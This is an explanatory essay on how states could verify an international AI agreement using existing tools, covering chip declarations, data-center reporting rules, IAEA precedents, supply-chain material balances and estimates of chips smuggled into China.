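# Verifying an International AI Agreement with Existing Technology

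## What would an AI agreement have to verify, and which tools exist already?

An international AI agreement is a commitment among states to limit or regulate how they build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed several, mostly because they fear that the most capable systems could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. The two states whose participation matters most, the United States and China, are rivals. Neither is likely to restrain itself based only on the other's promise, so each would want to check that the other was complying. No government can see from outside what a foreign AI model is capable of, so most proposals begin with the computers, which are easier to observe because they take up space, use electricity and are made in factories.

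### Chips, data centers and units

Advanced AI runs on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors specialized for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. They pass data to one another much faster than the graphics cards in gaming computers do, so thousands of them can work on a single job. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used this difference to exclude gaming cards. But Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the best consumer cards are nearly as capable as the specialized chips, so an agreement may have to cover them too or cap what they can do.

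AI chips mostly sit in data centers, which are buildings or parts of buildings that mainly house computers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, but Scher and Thiergart expect only a small fraction to hold AI chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

*Compute*, the field's word for computing power, can mean a stock of chips or an amount of calculation, which have different units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication, and a training run uses a total number of FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of the hardware. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the performance of an Nvidia H100 counts as two.

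An H100 at its peak performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 100 days at an average of 40 percent of that peak, they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took around 10²⁵ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts.

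An agreement can limit the total computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP, or the speed of the hardware, measured in FLOP/s. Checking the first requires someone to observe or reconstruct the training run, while checking the second involves counting hardware, which stays put. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four name thresholds. The point at which training becomes illegal ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Two of the four also cap speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak. Another would monitor anything above 16 H100s. The difficulty of verification depends heavily on which of these thresholds the negotiators choose.

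Training creates or improves a model. The developer feeds data through chips for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both, so counting them does not reveal which they are doing. Inference also needs much less communication between chips, from which Shavit concludes that once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. To enforce a rule about training, a forbidden training run therefore has to be detected before it finishes, or at least before the weights spread.

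### Why limit compute?

Treaties on missiles and nuclear weapons rely on physical measurements that trained experts on either side can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement exists for an AI system's potential to cause harm. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Data and algorithms are no easier to inspect, since anyone can copy them onto a drive.

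Chips are a better target for verification, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons: developers cannot do without them, large collections are hard to overlook, a government can withhold them, and inspectors can count them. Few firms make them, so an inspectorate would have only a short list of factories to deal with. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns.

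Compute is only a proxy for danger, though, and the relation between the two changes over time because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. A threshold that covers every dangerous model in one year will miss some a few years later unless the parties lower it, and each time they do, they have to monitor smaller clusters and more owners. Shavit conceded at the outset that the whole approach depends on large training runs continuing to produce the most advanced models. Even a well-enforced threshold may be the wrong one, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the question of which technical rules would reduce the risk as separate and still open.

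### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether a party keeps a rule. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a breach, from a diplomatic protest to sanctions to leaving the agreement. Most of the technical literature covers only detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten say explicitly that they do not specify the response to a breach or what would make it a deterrent.

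Wasil and colleagues consider verification good if it very probably catches a violation before the violator has gained a meaningful lead. Catching violations that early is demanding for AI because a training run may last only months. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when verification is weak, a state inclined to cheat has less to fear, and a state that meant to comply gains a motive to cheat first.

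Verification does not have to make violations impossible. Shavit models the monitored state as a "covert adversary", one that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A decent chance of discovery provides much of the deterrence against such a state. Refusal to cooperate is also informative. Nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses them access, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same presumption for AI, or a clause that makes refusal itself a violation.

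Some proposed devices would both verify and enforce an agreement, such as a chip that stops working without a valid license. States may find these devices harder to accept than cameras and satellites, which only observe, because whoever controls the license can disable the chip.

### Watching, tracking and finding

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any compute sufficient to break the agreement must be under somebody's control. They derive three tasks from it, building on a grouping in a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and others. The parties must monitor the chips they know about ("prevent escape from the control regime"), track new chips as factories produce them ("prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition"), and find hidden chips ("detect hidden capacity"). Most existing chips would come under supervision when states declare them on joining the agreement.

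If inspectors cannot tell whether a hall of known chips is complying, the parties can have it switched off, which is a crude but dependable fallback. An ordinary electricity meter helps confirm that it stays off. The full regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient is designed to let permitted computing continue. It combines inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring features on the chips themselves, and re-running a sample of the declared work. Without the newer parts of that regime, inspectors know where the chips are and whether they are running, but much less about what they compute.

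Tracking new chips has a similar fallback. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, so if all else failed, the parties could halt production at any plant they could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because such plants are too large and complex.

There is no equivalent for hidden chips, because nobody can switch off a site they do not suspect exists. Smaller sites are also harder to spot. A large data center needs cooling equipment that shows up on satellite images, but a small one looks like any other commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as thresholds fall. They put the failure point somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner does not try to hide them, and possibly well above that if the owner does.

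Nuclear history supports the same conclusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities, and its original agreements focused on the sites that states declared. Baker found that this system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and that Iraq nearly acquired a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the rules, and the stronger rules have had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating across all the strongest nuclear systems, and the count excludes any violations that were never discovered.

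The tasks also depend on one another. If tracking works, no new chips can reach a secret site, so the search for hidden chips only has to be done once, at the start. If some chips escape tracking, the hidden stock keeps growing and the search has to continue. Throughout, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that somebody carries out each task honestly, and they do not model how Washington and Beijing would check each other's work.

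### What counts as existing technology

Cameras, seals, power meters, satellites, customs records and human inspectors are already in routine use. Other verification equipment would first have to be invented, or hardened against a hostile government. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme built from the existing tools. Each state reports where its AI chips are and enters them in a registry. Inspectors visit, count the chips, and check that a random sample of the listed ones is present. Cameras and perimeter controls make sure that no chips leave between visits. Scher and Thiergart judge this scheme technically feasible today and rate the registry as achievable in under a year. The obstacle is political, because a state has to let the inspectors in.

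Cryptographic proofs of training, redesigned chips and purpose-built monitoring devices are not ready yet. A cryptographic proof would let a company show that it ran a particular computation without revealing its model or data. The monitoring devices include taps, trusted by both parties, that would record traffic on the cables between chips. Estimates of when these tools could be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues think that add-on devices might take as little as several months of focused work, and new features inside the chips several years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about verification hardware that states could use to check each other, with optimists estimating two years and tens of millions of dollars and pessimists saying it cannot be done.

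Location software for chips already sold is a borderline case. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that could indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) describes a US bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks through company attestations, inspections or signals from such software. Congress had not passed the bill by December 4, 2026, when Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman had cleared the way for attaching three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill.

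A chip that could prove its location to a rival government is harder to build. It would sign its messages with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine pose as that chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state, and they expect better ones to take at least two years.

Even an ordinary instrument can be available in one form and need research in another. A meter on a building's power supply is old technology, but a tamper-proof sensor that reads the power use of individual chips precisely enough to test a claim about their workload is a research project.

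| Task | Tools that exist | Tools still to be built or hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the known chips | Inspectors, cameras, seals, building-level power meters | Cryptographic proofs of training, chips that log their own work, trusted network taps |
| Track the new chips | Factory inspections, customs records, a registry of owners and locations | Chips that can prove their location to a rival state |
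| Find the hidden chips | Satellites, electricity records, informants, inspections of suspect sites | No major candidate |

The last row is lopsided because every method of finding hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from the eight proposals is something intelligence services or inspectors already do. Waiting for better hardware would greatly improve the monitoring of known chips but would hardly help to find hidden ones.

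### How the literature got here

Early proposals relied on new chip features. In the scheme that Shavit published in March 2023, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The chips' owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would randomly sample chips and test whether the training described in the transcript would have produced the snapshots, while supply-chain monitoring would ensure that no chips were missing from the pool. Shavit acknowledged a gap in the plan, which was that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. A month later, Baker also considered chip-based mechanisms, but the strongest nuclear verification systems had all grown out of weaker ones, which suggested a second approach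 of setting up a limited system early and expanding it when there was the political will.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described ten verification methods. Five need little or no help from the suspected state, such as satellite sensing and customs data. Three need its permission to inspect, and only two need special hardware. They also described ways to evade the methods a state can use unilaterally, such as putting a data center underground and dumping its heat into a lake, or buying through shell companies. They noted that even inspectors who can see the machines in a data center would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorized training run.

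That distinction explains most of an apparent disagreement among the longer reports that circulated in 2025. Scher and Thiergart believe that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computations can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The reports differ mainly in their assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that verification has to protect those secrets, which rules out letting a rival's inspectors look at the code.

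Baker and colleagues sorted six layers of verification by readiness. Three rely on chips or attached devices and still face unsolved problems. The other three, which could start soonest, rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three have precedents, but the report lists their effectiveness as unclear. It includes satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the eight proposals in 2026 and found that they focused more on supervising chips already under control than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

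## What would states have to declare, and how would a false declaration show?

Inspectors cannot supervise chips they don't know about, so most proposals begin by asking each state for a list of its chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed draft treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and they concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. A milder agreement could still use the same declaration.

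### The fields

The draft gives each state 120 days to submit a register of every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Each entry lists the cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects (the links between chips). The state must update the register at least every 90 days, announce each planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead, and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Otherwise, a state could claim that any missing chip had been scrapped.

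A separate article covers the chip factories that make the main processors and the high-bandwidth memory beside them, as well as testing, packaging and assembly.

The draft register does not require power capacity, owners or planned construction. A workable declaration should probably include all three, because outsiders could compare each with other records. Power capacity limits how many chips a site can run. If a state declares 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, at a site with a 30-megawatt supply, either the site has room to grow or the list is missing chips. Outsiders can match an owner's name with sales records. A list of planned sites lets other states watch a building before any chips arrive, and makes a large unlisted data center suspicious while it is still under construction.

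| Field | What outsiders can compare it with | What they take on trust without a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and coordinates | Satellite images, building permits | That the state has no other sites |
| Chip models and quantities | Manufacturers' sales, the site's power supply | The number actually in each hall |
| Serial numbers | Manufacturers' production records | That the chip with that number is in the building |
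| Power capacity | Grid connections, visible cooling equipment | How much of the power goes to AI chips |
| Owners and operators | Company registers, sales records | Who stands behind a shell company, and who rents the chips |
| Purchases and transfers | The seller's records, customs data | Resales inside the country |
| Planned construction | Satellite images, permits, equipment orders | What the owner will install |
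| Chip factories | Equipment makers' sales records | Monthly output and the share of chips that work |

Outsiders can check data center buildings fairly well, but they have difficulty checking what is inside. Company announcements can be unreliable even about the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of two data centers, Khazna's in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

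How well a state can check a declaration also depends on whether it can get the chipmaker's records. Washington could ask Nvidia which serial numbers went to Chinese buyers, but it has no such access to Huawei's production records, and Beijing has none to Nvidia's. Unless each side handed over its manufacturers' records along with its list of sites, its declaration would be much easier to check for imported chips than for domestic ones.

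Governments may balk at revealing where their data centers are, though they have revealed more sensitive locations before. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships, and Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The START I treaty of 1991 came with a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic arms. An AI declaration could also stay confidential between the parties.

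The lower the size threshold, the more work the first declaration involves. A threshold of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, covers many universities and small firms. Scher and colleagues consider a staged alternative in which states declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Staging would match the pace at which intelligence services can check the entries, but it would also give a cheating state more time to break up a cluster and hide the parts.

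### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state accurately reports nine of its ten data centers, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

Correctness is easier to check than completeness because inspectors can use the declaration to decide where to look, and they only need to check a sample. If 5 percent of the serial numbers on a long list belong to chips that are not there, a random check of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But a sample drawn from the list can't include a chip that the state left off. To test completeness, the other parties need an estimate of what the state owns that doesn't depend on the declaration.

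For chips, that estimate is still rough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the company that owns them. But the facilities it has identified house only 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments could do better. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold and distributed, and the first declaration consists entirely of chips already sold.

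A complete declaration must also cover how the chips are used. Baker and colleagues distinguish between ruling out hidden data centers and showing that all the computing in known ones is accounted for. A state could list every chip it owns but leave out a training run that used them.

How a false declaration would show depends on what it misstates. If a state lists chips that it has moved elsewhere, inspectors who visit the site will find them missing. If it shows inspectors the same chips at two sites, the serial numbers will repeat, provided that the declaration gives all locations as of a single date. If it understates the chips at a known site, the power supply there will be too large for the declared number. If it omits a whole site, there is no entry to check, and the other parties need outside evidence, such as a satellite image, a supplier's invoice, an informant, or a gap between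 the chips the state has received and the chips it has declared.

Even a false declaration helps, because it turns an ambiguous observation into evidence. A photograph of an unfamiliar data center proves nothing by itself. The draft treaty requires any cluster above the threshold to be in a declared facility, so one found elsewhere is a violation, and the accuser doesn't have to show that anyone used it to train a forbidden model.

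### How existing reporting duties have worked

Private companies own most AI chips, so before making a declaration, a government would have to collect the facts from them, which governments have begun trying to do.

In October 2023, US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal links. That is equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format, and larger than almost any cluster at the time. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final. The order shows that a government can define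 a cluster in law and ask for its location. It provides little evidence about whether such reports would be accurate, because it set up no inspections to check them. A company could also stay under the threshold by dividing its chips between two buildings.

China's government also gathers data on computing centers. Its industry ministry publishes national totals for server racks and computing power, and a state-backed platform has begun to link provincial platforms so that customers can find spare capacity. This could give the government some of the data it would need for a declaration. The totals alone would be of little use to the United States because they don't identify individual sites for inspectors to visit.

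The European Union has broader reporting rules, which cover data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for very roughly 500 H100s. Operators had to file their first reports by September 15, 2024, and have had to report by May 15 each year since, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's trade association. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) lists the required contents, including the owner, operator, floor area, installed power, data traffic and energy use. The rules are meant to save energy and water, so operators do not have to report the serial numbers of chips.

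For the first round, the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted reports from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers, or 35 percent. The rate was 73 percent in Germany, 50 in France, 15 in Ireland and 7 in Sweden, and six countries contributed no usable data. The 35 percent is uncertain because the assessment had no full list of Europe's data centers and estimated the total from industry contacts and a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. The 770 also include some sites below the EU's reporting threshold, because Germany's own law applies from 300 kilowatts. The EU therefore could not say exactly how incomplete its own register was, even with open borders and friendly governments.

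Simple arithmetic reveals errors in the reports that did arrive. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed IT power and about 15.5 million kilowatt-hours of IT energy use in a year. At full power it would have used about 150 million kilowatt-hours, so the averages imply that sites ran at a tenth of their capacity, while the medians imply nearly half. A few very inaccurate entries probably account for the difference, and the European Commission attributes similar oddities to outliers or confused units. An AI inspectorate would see many such contradictions in its first year, most of them clerical errors. It would need a routine for querying reports and accepting corrections before anyone alleged cheating.

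Some of the gaps were deliberate. Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, reports that several of the largest cloud companies refused to file and told the landlords of buildings where they were the only tenant not to file either. In the Netherlands, Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27 percent of the reporting facilities, with 48 percent of the reported floor space, left out their energy use. So the facilities that withheld the figure were on average about two and a half times as large as those that gave it. This pattern would be a problem for an arms control agreement, because the largest sites matter most.

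Rented space makes declarations harder even when everyone is willing to report. In a colocation center, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own computers. The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2024) argued that landlords would need equipment data from their tenants, and asked that tenants have until 2026 to supply it. An AI agreement would have to require both the owners of the chips and the owner of the building to report them.

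The companies said they were worried about confidentiality. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had lobbied successfully for a clause that keeps the data on individual sites secret. The Dutch authorities published their reporting forms anyway, and Uptime Institute says operators fear that other countries will follow. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report, but it also stops journalists, researchers and neighbors from noticing false entries. This secrecy may ease a little, because in September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme under which individual data centers would display sustainability labels from 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026).

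I would be wrong to read 35 percent as a forecast for an AI treaty.

The duty was in its first year, and few governments had much at stake. A state that had signed an arms control agreement would have stronger reasons to make its companies answer. Germany and Sweden were under the same EU regulation, which suggests that national enforcement explains much of the gap between them.

### Testing a declaration against everything else

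The IAEA judges whether a state's nuclear declaration is believable through a process it calls state evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three sources of information for this process: the state's declarations, what inspectors measured and saw, and everything else, including news, scientific papers, commercial data and information from other governments. Analysts compare these sources and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

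The declaration includes an itemized list of the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. Krawec proposes a confidential equivalent for data centers, listing chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

She is more hopeful about the third stream. The IAEA keeps a database that automatically collects open-source material about nuclear technology twice a day and tags it by country and facility. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then confirm or discard the entries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI from shipping records, patents, company announcements and research papers, without needing any government's permission.

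Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper about a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which would take about 10,000 H100s. If the largest cluster its government has declared holds 4,000, an analyst could ask the government to explain the difference. The laboratory may have rented chips abroad or combined several sites, and the government can produce the contract or the records. If it cannot, the parties have grounds for further investigation.

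This method needs sources that the declaring state does not control. A government that wants to hide a data center can also instruct the local utility, the customs office and the company register to make their records match its declaration. Evidence from foreign suppliers, satellites and defectors is harder for it to control. The IAEA has limited means of finding secret sites and, as Baker explains, relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably each run their own evaluation of the other, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly supports such parallel efforts.

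### South Africa's declaration

South Africa is the best-known case of inspectors checking after the fact whether a state's declaration was complete. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and facilities. The inventory did not mention the bombs, which the treaty did not require South Africa to disclose.

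The agency's member states asked it to check whether the inventory was complete. Inspectors could count the enriched uranium in front of them, but they also had to find out whether there had ever been more. So they went through years of operating records from the pilot plant that had produced the weapons-grade uranium. The uranium-235 that entered the plant had to equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the waste, which let them estimate how much weapons-grade material the plant could have made. They then compared the estimate with the declared stock, though old measurements left a margin of error.

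In March 1993, President de Klerk revealed the weapons program to parliament. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team, and they visited the former weapons sites, studied the surviving documents and oversaw the disabling of two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete.

The conclusion took almost two years, even though the government was giving up its weapons voluntarily and let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked. A suspicious rival verifying an AI agreement would get less help and have less time, since a training run can finish in a few months. The inspectors also had to reconstruct the history of only one enrichment plant. Chips come from a few factories but then pass through distributors, cloud companies and resellers, so inspectors would have to trace them much further, using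 the chip material balance.

South Africa's inventory also did not show what the material had been used for. Similarly, an accurate list of chips would not show which models had already been trained on them.

Old records made the South African check possible, even though officials had destroyed many documents about the weapons. States that expect to negotiate an AI agreement could prepare now by requiring chip makers, distributors and data center owners to keep their sales, shipping and electricity records. They could do this before agreeing on a threshold. If they wait, companies may discard records that inspectors will later need.

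## How completely can AI chips be counted through the supply chain?

A state's declaration is easier to test if the other parties already know roughly how many chips it could have. Factory and sales records can supply that estimate, because nearly every AI chip is made in one of a few plants and then sold. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on searching for secret data centers. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a search for large buildings could miss the chips used in such a run.

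### From the lithography machine to the data center

Lithography machines print the circuits of AI chips onto silicon wafers. ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, ships a few dozen a year, so a monitor could keep a list of every machine and its location. The list would give an upper limit on the number of wafers those machines can print, but not the number of AI chips, because the same machines also print processors for phones and laptops.

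TSMC uses these machines to make almost all of the world's most advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates. A monitor at its factories could count the wafers started for each customer's design and then the dies, the processors cut from each wafer. Some dies fail testing, and manufacturers treat their failure rates as trade secrets. A dishonest factory could mark good dies as scrap and sell them secretly, so the monitor would also have to count the rejects and watch their destruction.

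Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A monitor could count the stacks each customer receives from these producers.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step with its CoWoS process, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Packaging is probably the best single step at which to count chips, because the parts only become a working AI chip there. Packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A cheater who stole dies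 would still need memory and somewhere to package them.

Counts at one step of the supply chain can be used to check counts at another. An Nvidia B200 contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If a packaging plant received 8 million stacks for B200s and shipped 900,000 finished chips, it would have used 7.2 million stacks and would have to explain the other 800,000. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a public version of this test. It calculates the wafers, packaging and memory that estimated chip sales would have required, then compares the result with industry estimates of supply.

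After packaging, companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus build the chips into servers and sell them to cloud companies, laboratories, distributors and resellers. A monitor could record which serial numbers went into each server and who bought it, but every handover adds a company that may keep poor records or lie. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A monitor could therefore follow most new chips to their owners by dealing with just these five.

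After delivery, a chip can take weeks or months to go from the loading dock into a running data center, so a delivery record alone does not confirm that it got there. Confirming that requires someone to count the chips on site.

### The material balance

A monitor can combine these counts into a material balance, which for one country over one period is:

*chips unaccounted for = opening stock + production + imports − exports − certified scrap − closing stock*

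The closing stock includes chips that are installed, in transit or in storage. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out.

The IAEA keeps the same kind of account of nuclear material, as it did for South Africa's enrichment plant, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles powders and liquids, this difference is almost never zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. Analysts therefore check whether it is larger than measurement error could explain. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error leaves 80 kilograms in doubt, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

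AI chips are separate objects with serial numbers, like sealed fuel assemblies, for which the IAEA expects no difference between the records and the physical count. If every factory, shipper and owner kept honest records, those records would also match the chips exactly, and any gap would mean that a record was missing, mistaken or falsified. Today's public estimates fall far short of this standard because their compilers have no access to the serial numbers and rely on revenue and press reports.

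Because AI chips differ in performance, monitors would need a separate balance for each model. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 4,300 of them. If all chips were counted together, losing a thousand new ones would look no worse than losing a thousand old ones. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power.

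They would also have to decide what it means for a chip to belong to a country. A Chinese company can own chips in Malaysia or rent them from a Singaporean firm. A count of chips in China would miss both, though either could be used to train a model for a Chinese laboratory.

### What the public figures leave open

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Epoch does not attribute 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to Chinese customers as a group, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies that Epoch knows about and to unknown owners.

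Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures in chips, but they almost certainly mean H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* gives China's stock at the end of 2025 as 1.16 million H100-equivalents, very close to the 1.12 million above.

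Most of the 4.5 million untraced chips are probably not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them but would leave on the order of a million untraced, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

Epoch's figure of 15.7 million for the chips it did trace is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* allocates sales to owners using a statistical model built on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it does not try to locate the chips. It generally counts a chip once the maker books the revenue, which may happen when the chip reaches a server assembler. It leaves out unsold inventory and does not adjust for smuggling. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database it draws on, most of the 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference of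 1.4 million, which is enough for 140 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

The stock has also grown a lot since then. Factories shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held through 2026, sales that year would be about 33 million H100-equivalents, and the total stock would reach about 53 million. That fits Epoch's separate finding that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

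The table converts percentage errors into sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Stock, in H100-equivalents | A 1% error leaves open | A 5% error leaves open | Error equal to one site of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese customers, end of 2025: 1.12 million | 11,200 (1 site) | 56,000 (5 sites) | 0.9% |
| World, end of 2025: 20.2 million | 202,000 (20 sites) | 1.01 million (101 sites) | 0.05% |
| World, end of 2026, extrapolated: 53 million | 530,000 (53 sites) | 2.65 million (265 sites) | 0.02% |

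The row for Chinese customers is too optimistic on its own, because it covers only chips that sellers knew were going to China. A chip sold to a company in Singapore and then smuggled into China is an error in the world account. But it would be unreasonable to assume that every chip missing worldwide ended up in one secret cluster.

Even if the percentage error stays the same, the absolute error grows every year, as the last two rows show. At the end of 2025, ruling out a hidden site of 100,000 by accounting alone would have required a worldwide count accurate to about 0.5 percent. Monitors using serial numbers might achieve that accuracy for new chips, but estimates based on revenue cannot.

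### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has inadvertently tested how well sellers and governments track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

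Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the cases reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived. Then it scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter had been detected, which gave a median of 530,000.

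At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who bypass the dealers, it arrived at a median of 700,000 chips for both years together. The headline figure is a weighted blend of the two results.

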